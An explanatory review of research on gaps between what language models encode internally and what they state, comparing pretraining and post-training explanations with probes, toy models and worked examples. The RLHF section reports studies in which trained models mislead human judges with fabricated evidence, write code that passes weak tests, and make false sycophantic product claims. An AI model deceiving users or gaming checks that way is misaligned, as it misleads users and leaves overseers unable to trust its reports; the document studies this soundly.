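# Gaps between internal knowledge and stated answers in language models before post-training

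## Base models, internal probes and stated answers

Researchers can test whether a large language model separates true statements from false ones in two ways. They can ask the model and score its answers, or they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true from false using only the numbers the network computes while it processes a statement. The two methods sometimes disagree, and the probe tends to be more accurate on average. Some researchers have concluded that language models hold knowledge they do not express, and a few have spoken of lying.

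Developers train chat assistants to give answers that users like, and this training may make a model's stated answers differ from what it has computed internally. If this training were the only cause, a model without it should show no gap. Testing this requires care about which models count as not having had such training.

### Pretraining and what comes after it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text (web pages, textbooks, academic papers, code) and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next. This objective rewards predicting the text, whether or not the text is true. If a web page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, training on that page makes "Sydney" slightly more probable in that context, just as training on a correct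 page does for "Canberra".

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. The model still predicts the next token, but only the tokens of the response count towards the training signal. In preference training, developers raise the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for its own outputs, for instance when a program confirms that an answer is correct. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, define post-training as any method that aims to make a model follow instructions well, including reinforcement learning applied straight to a pretrained model. A base model, or pretrained-only model, has had no post-training.

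This definition excludes some models that never became chatbots. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the best-known paper on the subject, covers six models. UnifiedQA had already been fine-tuned on question answering, and T0 had been fine-tuned on data that included nine of the paper's ten test datasets. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa themselves, on labelled examples of logical inference, to get usable answers from them. GPT-J had only been pretrained.

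Fine-tuning on questions with known answers directly rewards the network for separating right answers from wrong ones, so a probe may pick up a distinction that fine-tuning sharpened or even created. It also changes the model's stated answers, which can widen or narrow the gap between them and what the probe finds. T0 was fine-tuned this way, so a gap in T0 is a gap after post-training and does not show whether one existed before.

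Recent base models have often seen instruction data before post-training begins. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its base models go through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", then a shorter stage on long documents. The midtraining data include instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes instruction-formatted data as a frequent ingredient of midtraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that no one can rule out that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral learned partly from the outputs of other language models.

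Such models still count as base models here because their developers trained them only to predict text, though some of that text may have closely resembled an assistant's answers. Older models such as GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) are less capable but provide cleaner evidence, since they were released before chat assistants' output became common on the web.

### Reading the hidden states

A language model consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but never on later ones, and the next token depends on the state at the last position after the final layer. So if a prompt presents a statement and then asks whether it is true, information about the statement can affect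 the answer only through the states at later positions.

To train a probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values. Laubrock uses a public set of matched pairs about cities, with items such as "The city of Bokaro is in India." The researcher runs the model on each statement, saves the hidden state **h** at a chosen layer and position, and fits

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

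The weighted sum **w** · **h** multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds the results. The constant b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to a value p between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the statement is true. Logistic regression fits **w** and b so that p is high for the true training statements and low for the false ones, without changing the language model. The probe then classifies statements outside its training data, normally as true when p exceeds one half, and the share it gets right is the probe accuracy.

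Since **w** has one entry for every number in the hidden state, it defines a direction in the space of possible states. The term "truth direction" comes from this.

Trying thirty layers and reporting only the best can overstate how well a probe works, because one layer may score well by chance. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, avoid this by choosing the layer on the training data alone, while Laubrock fixes it in advance at two thirds of the way through the network when comparing models. Some probes need no labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced. They treat the supervised probe as an upper limit on how well the unlabelled one can perform.

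### Getting an answer out of a base model

A base model continues text. Given "Question: Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Answer:", it may well continue with "Yes", but a list of options or a second quiz question would also be a reasonable guess. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model can predict the text well by completing a question with a wrong option and then remarking that it is incorrect. They conclude that one cannot simply treat a base model's output as an attempt at the correct answer. This matters for the gap between internal knowledge and stated answers because a false completion need not conflict with anything the network has computed about the truth.

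With that caution in place, there are two ways to score a stated answer. The researcher can let the model write freely and grade the result, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to a few fixed answers, such as "True" and "False", and count the more probable one as its answer. Comparing probabilities always yields an answer, which is why most work on base models does it. It involves more choices than one might expect, however. Laubrock takes the difference

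log p("True") − log p("False"),

adds up the probabilities of each word's spellings with and without a leading space, and averages over both orders in which the prompt can name the options. He also checks how much of the model's total probability the two words hold between them. For negated statements ("The city of Bokaro is not in China") the figure was only 18% and 25% in the two Gemma 3 base models he tested. A comparison of "True" with "False" still produces a winner there, although most of the probability lay on other continuations.

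The scoring method alone can change a model's measured accuracy considerably. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It scored 84.8% when it answered freely and 94.3% when they compared only YES with NO, largely because 113 of the free answers contained neither word. Base models have not been trained to follow a requested format, so there is little reason to expect them to follow it more reliably.

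Models can also lean towards one label regardless of the question. Burns and colleagues correct for this by moving the cut-off until the two labels come out equally often. This raised GPT-J's average stated-answer accuracy across their ten datasets from 53.2% to 56.0%. They call the corrected accuracy "calibrated", but "threshold-adjusted" is clearer because calibration more often means that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

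### The probe-generation gap

The probe-generation gap is probe accuracy minus stated-answer accuracy on the same questions. "Generation" here includes answers that come from comparing probabilities.

An invented example shows what this number leaves out. Suppose a researcher puts 100 yes-no questions to a model and a probe:

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 55 | 25 | 80 |
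| Probe wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

On 100 questions, probe accuracy is 80% and stated-answer accuracy is 60%, a gap of 20 points. The cases of interest are the 25 questions on which only the probe is right. The gap is smaller than 25 points because it subtracts the 5 questions on which only the output is right. Rather different models could therefore have the same gap. Only the probe might be right on 20 questions and only the output on none, or the counts might be 40 and 20.

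The count of 25 is also misleading on its own, because random guessing would get about half of the model's 40 errors right, producing about 20 "hidden" answers by chance. The relevant measure is how far the probe's accuracy exceeds 50% on the questions the model gets wrong. Here its accuracy is 62.5% (25 of 40). Real results can be about this modest. Villuri and colleagues found that a probe was correct on 63.4% of the 82 verdicts that Qwen3-4B, again a post-trained model, got wrong.

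*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) directly compares base models' stated answers with those of linear probes trained on their internal representations. On CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, GPT-J's stated answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions derived from web searches, the figures were 61.8% and 62.5%. On BoolQ and on SciQ, a set of science questions, the stated answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Averaging the two sets of probabilities, with a weight tuned on separate examples, beat the probe alone in four of six combinations of model and dataset, so the outputs contained information that the probe did not capture.

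Burns and colleagues report a gap of similar size to the one on CREAK, 56.0% against 78.1% for GPT-J, even after the threshold adjustment. So a gap can appear without post-training, but it is less clear how much it means. An accuracy of 50.4% on true-or-false claims is about what guessing would achieve, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would change the CREAK result substantially. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which the model was not given.

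### Decodable, used, known

Papers on this subject often conflate three claims: that the truth can be decoded from a model's hidden states, that the model uses it to produce its answer, and that the model knows it.

A probe that succeeds on new statements shows that their truth can be decoded, but that may be a weak finding. Laubrock trained probes to tell human from AI-written German texts. On short chat messages, probes deep in the network reached a typical d′ of 1.35 (d′ measures how well two classes separate, and zero means no separation). A probe on the averaged token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48, and a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73. The deep probes therefore showed nothing beyond what the wording revealed. The truth of a factual claim is harder to guess from its wording, but truth probes still need to be compared with classifiers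 that use only the wording.

A probe might read a feature that plays no part in the model's output, as Liu and colleagues warn. To test whether a feature affects the answer, researchers change the model's hidden states and observe the result. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They saved the hidden states from a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France"), inserted them one at a time while the model processed a matching false one ("The city of Seattle is in France"), and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". It moved when the inserted state came from the city, the country or the last token, so the base model's answer depends on what those states contain.

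This does not show that the model's answer depends on the particular direction a probe has found. To test that, researchers can add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, a technique known as steering, and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

Probes can also decode information that a model largely fails to use in its answers. On the negated city statements, Laubrock's probes separated true from false perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. The answers of the Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B base models also ranked every true statement above every false one, but several other base models did poorly.

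"Knows" is the hardest of the three words, partly because authors define it differently. For Villuri and colleagues, a model knows a verdict to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the hidden states, so "known" means "decodable". In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair correct answers with incorrect ones and define knowledge, relative to a scoring method, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge when a score based on its internal states yields a higher share than every score based on its output probabilities. Their definition averages over all phrasings of a question, though their experiment used only one phrasing per question. They found an average relative gap of 40%, but they tested three instruction-tuned models, so the figure does not apply to base models.

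In ordinary usage, knowing an answer means more than either definition requires. Someone who knows an answer can usually give it with some confidence, even when the question is reworded. Liu and colleagues found that most disagreements between GPT-J or GPT2-XL and their probes occurred when one of the two was uncertain, and that confident contradictions were common only on the CREAK dataset. Burns and colleagues note that their method depends on the model being able to judge whether an input is true and actually doing so, and they do not claim to know when that happens. Most of the evidence on base models shows that truth can be decoded from their internal states. Some of it also shows that the model uses this information, but very little shows that the model knows the answer in the ordinary sense.

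A gap in a base model would show that post-training is not needed to produce one, but post-training could still change the gap. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that most of the network components behind a model's tendency to agree with the user already exist in the base model, but some of them have more than twice the effect after instruction tuning. Laubrock found that post-training fixed the poor answers about negated statements but, on average, made the answers about authorship worse.

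## The view that pretraining produces the gap

Training a model only to predict text may be enough to make it represent truth and also output falsehoods, because the objective rewards both. If so, the probe-generation gap would exist before post-training.

### The imitation argument

Burns and colleagues observe that truth is useful for many tasks, so common training objectives can lead a model to represent it. The same objectives can also lead the model to output false text. For example, a model that learns to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions. They attribute the false output to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they doubt that larger models alone would solve the problem.

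Tracking truth can help a model predict text, even text that is often false. A review that opens with complaints will probably contain more, so a model that represents the tone of the opening predicts the rest better. Similarly, a page containing the false claim that vaccines contain microchips is more likely than most pages to contain another. To use this pattern, a model has to detect that the claim is false, which means comparing it with what it learned from other texts. It therefore benefits from storing the correct facts, detecting departures from them, and giving a higher probability to further departures after the first. When it then gives a high probability to a false continuation, its hidden states may still contain the correct answer.

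A small invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 90% of pages come from reliable sources, whose statements are false 2% of the time, and 10% come from unreliable sources, whose statements are false 70% of the time. Before reading anything, a model that has learned these rates should expect a false statement with probability

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.088.

If the first statement turns out to be false, the probability that the source is unreliable rises to 0.07 / 0.088, or 79.5%. The probability that the next statement is also false is then

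0.795 × 0.7 + 0.205 × 0.02 ≈ 0.561.

| Statements so far | Source is unreliable | Next statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| One false | 79.5% | 56.1% |
| Two false | 99.3% | 69.5% |
| Two true | 1.0% | 2.7% |

A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, which receives the whole 56.1%. A single false statement is therefore enough to make the model's stated answer wrong, even though the model has lost none of its knowledge of the subject. On an open question, a false context can make the model much less confident without making its top answer wrong. If ten wrong answers share the 69.5% equally, each gets about 7%, and the correct answer is still the most probable at 30.5%.

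### Inferring the author

No source is right about everything, so it is unclear how a model could learn one notion of truth that covers vaccines, history and arithmetic. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models do this by grouping authors. The paper treats each text as the product of an "agent", such as the BBC, with its own beliefs and style. Agents that tend to be truthful share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and so form a cluster, which the paper calls a persona. A model that infers the persona from the context can predict how truthful an author will be on a topic even if it has never seen that author write about it.

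Their evidence from a large language model comes from Alpaca, which is instruction-tuned, so it cannot show what pretraining does by itself. They trained a probe to predict whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, given only a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses) of about 65%, which is modest. It also predicts the truthfulness of a future answer, while the probes in the previous section classify statements as true or false.

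Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on truthful answers to some of the questions, Alpaca answered 74% of the others truthfully, up from 39%. Training on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%, and training on ordinary question-answer pairs from two other datasets did not improve it. Joshi and colleagues infer that fine-tuning switched the model to a truthful persona, because the facts in the training questions did not help answer the test questions. They acknowledge, however, that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so the model could have learned a shortcut. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, while training on untruthful answers cut it to 30.7%.

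Their arithmetic experiment is more informative about pretraining, because they trained small models from scratch with no post-training. Each equation began with a label for the agent that produced it. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 under the true one (addition) and 1 under the false one (subtraction). When each agent was either truthful about every operator or untruthful about every operator, a probe could predict whether the model would answer truthfully, even for operators absent from the probe's training data. When each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, the probe's results were worse and varied more between runs.

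Joshi and colleagues then tested whether the model computes only the answer that suits the agent, using an operator that it had never seen certain agents use. For an untruthful agent, the model favoured the false answer, yet a probe on its last layer recovered the true answer 92.7% of the time and the false one 96.4%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation scored 47.8% and 24.6%, so some of this accuracy may reflect general information about the numbers. The remaining accuracy suggests that the model computes both answers and then picks one. Its decodable and stated answers therefore differed without any post-training, although the model was tiny and received labels identifying the agents. Joshi and colleagues suggest that if large models work the same way, fine-tuning can make them more truthful by changing which answer they pick, without teaching them a new one.

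In 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed a more recent form of this account, the persona selection model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) summarises it as the view that pretraining inclines a model to take on the part of whoever is writing, so it constantly looks for the persona that best fits the context. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies any knowledge of DNA. The paper treats it as an open question whether such role-play changes only the model's output or also its internal representation of truth. The pretraining view holds only if at least part of that representation survives role-play, since otherwise a probe would find nothing that the answer leaves out.

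### How a small model learns to encode truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model can learn to separate true statements from false ones without author labels or differences in style. They rely on the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

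They support the hypothesis with 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is fairly indirect because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would also be labelled false.

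Each example in their artificial training data has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has exactly one correct attribute, g(x). The parameter ρ is the probability that an example is true, meaning that both attributes are correct. In the remaining examples, both attributes are random. At ρ = 0.99, one example in a hundred is false, and the first pair nearly always shows whether the example is true.

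A model that ignores the opening pair can do no better than give the correct final attribute a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the pair can be almost certain of the correct attribute after "France, Paris" and spread its probability evenly after "France, Rome". With many possible attributes, checking reduces the average prediction loss on the final attribute by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

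The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at 0.99, about 0.011 bits at 0.999 and zero at 1.0.

#### Memorization, then truth encoding

The main experiment used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The model had a single layer of attention, which lets the hidden state at one position draw on earlier positions. A normalization step then rescaled each state to a standard length. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 batches of 128 examples and fitted probes during training, using equal numbers of true and false examples each time.

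Within about 1,000 batches the model had memorized the facts. It then gave the correct final attribute a probability close to 1 even when the opening pair was false, so its loss on false examples was high. Probes could not yet tell true examples from false ones. That changed abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model began to lower the probability of the correct attribute in false examples. This order is to be expected, since a model cannot recognise "Rome" as the wrong capital of France until it has learned the right one.

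#### What normalization does

To find out how the network detects a false pair, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a simpler version in which every token has its own coordinate and attention gives equal weight to all positions so far. In this version "France" contributes a push towards the output "Paris" and a term that cancels "France" itself. "Paris" contributes the reverse: a term for "France" and a push away from the output "Paris". Together, the pair adds

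−α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁ u(g(x)) − β₂ u(y)

to the hidden state. Here e and u are the input and output directions of a token, g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs, and the four coefficients are positive. For "France, Paris" the terms cancel in pairs, completely if the coefficients are equal. For "France, Rome" they leave traces of France, Italy, Paris and Rome. A false pair therefore produces a longer hidden state.

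Normalization divides the state by its length, which lets a linear probe detect this difference. Each state contains a component that marks its position and equals 1 whether the pair is true or false. In the simplest case, where all four coefficients equal 1, the squared length of the state at the first attribute is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. After normalization, the position component is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for a true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for a false one, so a cut-off between these values separates true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, no linear probe could separate them at this point in the simplified model. In the fully trained model, probes also performed at chance before the normalization step and succeeded after it.

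The same rescaling changes the model's answer. The hidden state is shorter after a true pair, so dividing by its length leaves a stronger push towards "British" as Churchill's nationality. After "France, Rome" that push is weaker and equals the leftover push towards "Paris". The hidden state still contains the correct answer, but the model gives it less probability.

#### Why a few false examples are enough

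Raising ρ delayed the truth encoding, but it still emerged at ρ = 0.999. At that setting, one example in a thousand was false, or about 6,400 over 50,000 batches, and checking the opening pair still reduced the loss slightly. At ρ = 1.0, the opening pair did not help predict whether the final attribute would be correct, and no encoding emerged.

The simplified model, by contrast, develops a truth direction even at ρ = 1.0. Its fixed attention keeps mixing the opening pair into later states, whether or not that helps. When attention is trainable, training on true examples alone shifts it towards the current subject, and the information about the opening pair is lost. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this may explain the failure at 1.0, but not why the encoding emerges below 1.0 when attention is trainable.

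The model needed very little falsehood, which is encouraging for the pretraining view. However, the opening pair in the artificial data predicted the final attribute almost perfectly. Falsehoods in real text cluster much more loosely, so training may reward tracking them less.

### Evidence from pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small but more conventional transformers on simple English statements, such as where someone works, again pairing true statements with true ones and false with false. The models memorized the facts quickly, then developed a truth encoding and became less confident after false statements. Each model saw only one type of fact, so the experiment does not show that a single truth direction would apply to different types, such as workplaces and native languages.

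They then tested Llama-3-8B, which they treat as a pretrained model, on statements about which language a person speaks. After two false statements, the probability of the correct answer to the next one was 4.55 times lower than after two true statements. A probe separated true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. To find out whether the model uses this distinction, they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones and added three times the difference to the hidden states at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, so the direction affects the output, as the view requires. But the experiment did not measure how often the top answer was wrong, so it does not give the size of a probe-generation gap.

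Pythia-6.9B gives a clearer view of pretraining because EleutherAI released checkpoints from throughout the training run. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each checkpoint four statements, the first three either all true or all false. They recorded how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how much more uncertain its prediction was after false statements than after true ones. They also trained a probe to tell the two contexts apart and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one (0.5 is guessing).

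| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

By the end of pretraining, this model encoded whether the context was true, and its predictions were less certain after a false one. The details match the small model less well. The encoding grew gradually, alongside memorization, perhaps because real training data keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalization made true and false separable in Pythia. The signal built up over many layers, so large models probably use other or additional mechanisms.

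### When the falsehood is consistent

In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. This definition works when errors are rare and random, but many real falsehoods are common and systematic.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on texts containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. He measured how much probability the correct solution received compared with all the wrong ones that his error generator could produce, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference on the main set of texts. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, no model favoured the correct solution.

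Prediction alone may therefore not lead a model to treat a consistent falsehood as false. This is a problem for the imitation argument, which uses common misconceptions as its standard example. If most texts repeat a misconception, a model that equates truth with frequency will encode it as true, so the model's answer and hidden states will agree and both will be wrong. Under the inferred-author account, a gap can still arise if the misconception comes mainly from authors whom the model can recognise as unreliable on other subjects.

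### Predictions and the problem of neutral prompts

On the pretraining view, base models should show a probe-generation gap that is larger when the context suggests an unreliable author and smaller when it suggests a careful one. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) reports a similar pattern in behaviour, with a model's truthfulness mirroring how truthful it was earlier in the interaction in some contexts but staying constant in others. Burns and colleagues' test with wrong answers in the prompt gave weaker support, because the wrong answers had little effect on most of their models.

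The view explains errors on neutral prompts less well. In the invented example, the chance of a false statement with no prior context was 8.8%, so a model that samples its answers would be wrong 8.8% of the time. But most studies of base models take the more probable of two answers as the model's answer. On that measure, the model would never be wrong, because the true answer always has a probability of 91.2%. The view can explain a wrong answer only if a false statement was more likely than a true one for that question. This is plausible for popular misconceptions or loaded questions, but much less so for ordinary factual claims.

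Yet base models show gaps even on ordinary claims with no misleading context, as GPT-J did on CREAK. A bare true-or-false question could suggest a certain kind of author, perhaps a quiz writer who includes as many false claims as true ones, and this might make the model unsure which label comes next, but a model that used its knowledge of each claim would still favour the right label. An inferred unreliable author also does not readily explain why most of the disagreements that Liu and colleagues found outside CREAK involved an uncertain model or probe, since a model imitating such an author should make errors even on facts it has learned well.

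## The view that post-training produces the gap

Post-training could explain wrong answers to neutral questions more directly. It rewards the model for something other than matching text, such as giving answers that people like, and a false answer can sometimes earn that reward even when nothing in the prompt suggests an unreliable author. This training must change the model's output, but it can leave information about what is true in earlier layers. The stated answers could then get worse while a probe still found the truth about as easily as before.

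At least five mechanisms could do this, and they predict different things for a base model.

| Mechanism | Resulting gap | Prediction for a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for human approval teach agreeable or convincing falsehoods | The model states a falsehood although its hidden states encode the truth | No gap from this cause |
| Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks teaches it to guess | The habit of guessing spreads to facts the model has stored | A smaller gap |
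| Preference training or reinforcement learning distorts confidence | The model's probabilities no longer match how often it is right | Better calibration, but much the same gap in accuracy |
| The model learns to refuse or withhold | The model gives no answer to a question it could answer | A gap of another kind, for instance when it continues the text without answering |
| Tuning weakens access to stored facts | A fact remains in the hidden states but no longer reaches the output | A smaller gap |

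### Rewards for approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer a certain kind of false answer, the reward model will probably learn to score it highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found such a tendency in existing preference data, where people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

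The effect on the language model depends on how it behaved before this training. According to the same summary, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the direction of the change depends on whether agreement and reward go together among the answers the earlier model gives. A standard form of RLHF shows why. It raises the reward but penalises departures from the earlier model, and the best solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

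π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)),

where π₀(y) is the answer's earlier probability, r(y) is its reward and β sets how strongly training pursues reward. If the earlier model agreed with a user's false claim with probability p, then at small β the probability of agreement grows with β at the rate

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards for agreeing and for not agreeing.

In an invented example, the earlier model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and training gives every agreeing answer the reward r₁ and every other answer r₀. If β(r₁ − r₀) = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e² ≈ 7.4, from 0.25 to 1.85, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. Its most probable answer is now false, whereas the earlier model's was correct, although training has taught it nothing new about the subject. This is the strongest form of the post-training view, because a question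 with no gap before RLHF can have one afterwards.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a related effect in real models and human judges. In one task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. They fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model on existing answers and arguments, then applied reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, the other on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the other task, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on correct programs and rewarded it for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Thirty-five people then judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with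 ten minutes for each.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model made up more convincing evidence for its wrong answers about stories and wrote programs that were harder to read.

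These results show that people became worse at spotting errors, but not that the model had the correct answer internally. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, but it performed little better than chance on the trained model. They had trained the probe on answers about whether the model was a helpful AI, rather than on true and false answers to the tasks, so its failure does not show that the information was absent. Both models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning before the first measurement, so the comparison does not include the base models.

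Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more basic objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward model's input left out the story entirely, so the model could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real judges don't check everything either.

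Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during reinforcement learning, whereas it had barely improved in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the other changes also account for some of the difference from the original results. They did not repeat the human study, and they examined the programming task only briefly, finding that the code had truncated roughly a third of the prompts. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

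The missing text matters even more for the question of internal knowledge, because a model that never received the decisive passage has no correct answer for a probe to find. The model's argument may be misleading, but it does not contradict anything in the model's hidden states.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring such a contradiction because the model it tested sometimes received the relevant fact in its prompt. The researchers used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which an assistant had information about each product and the user saw only its price. They varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this open. A second language model then judged what the assistant had told the user.

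Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where its information showed otherwise. After RLHF aimed at user satisfaction, it did so in 67.9%. When the information left the matter open, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also asked the model about the feature in multiple-choice form and used its answer probabilities to measure belief. The probabilities changed less than the model's claims to the user, so the researchers conclude that the model mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

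This is fairly good evidence that training for approval can make a model tell users something different from what it answers elsewhere. However, the multiple-choice answers are also outputs, so the experiment compares two ways of asking the model and does not measure a probe-generation gap. Liang and colleagues use "base LLM" to mean the model before RLHF, which may already have had some training after pretraining. Some false claims also occurred before RLHF, so their results fit the idea that RLHF amplifies an existing tendency.

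### Guessing and damaged recall

Supervised fine-tuning could produce false answers without any reward for pleasing people. If the training answers contain facts the model never learned, it has to produce answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. Several researchers, including John Schulman, suspected that this would teach models to make things up.

Guessing alone does not create a probe-generation gap. If a model lacks a fact, its guess will usually be wrong, and a probe should not find the right answer either. Guessing can contribute to the gap only if the habit extends to questions whose answers the model has stored.

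Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and first estimated which answers the model knew. For each question they built ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. They recorded the model's most probable answer to each prompt and also sampled 16 answers with some randomness. They called a fact "Unknown" if the model never gave the correct answer and "HighlyKnown" if its most probable answer was correct for every prompt. Two intermediate categories covered the rest.

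They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set. After 50 passes through the data, the model had learned every training answer, but its test accuracy had fallen, and the drop was larger for sets with more Unknown facts. Stopping after five to ten passes, when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, avoided most of this drop because the model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. The smaller number of known facts in these sets does not fully explain the drop, since removing the Unknown facts and training on the rest gave better results.

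A simple equation described accuracy on the test questions fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U,

where K and U are the known and Unknown facts that the model has learned to answer correctly, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning a given number of Unknown facts thus cost about as much accuracy as learning the same number of known ones gained.

The clearest sign of harm to stored knowledge comes from a model fine-tuned only on Unknown facts. The base model had answered all the HighlyKnown test questions correctly. The fine-tuned model scored 95.6% on them when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. A model fine-tuned only on HighlyKnown facts scored 98.4% after 50 passes, so the drop came from training on new facts, not from longer training alone.

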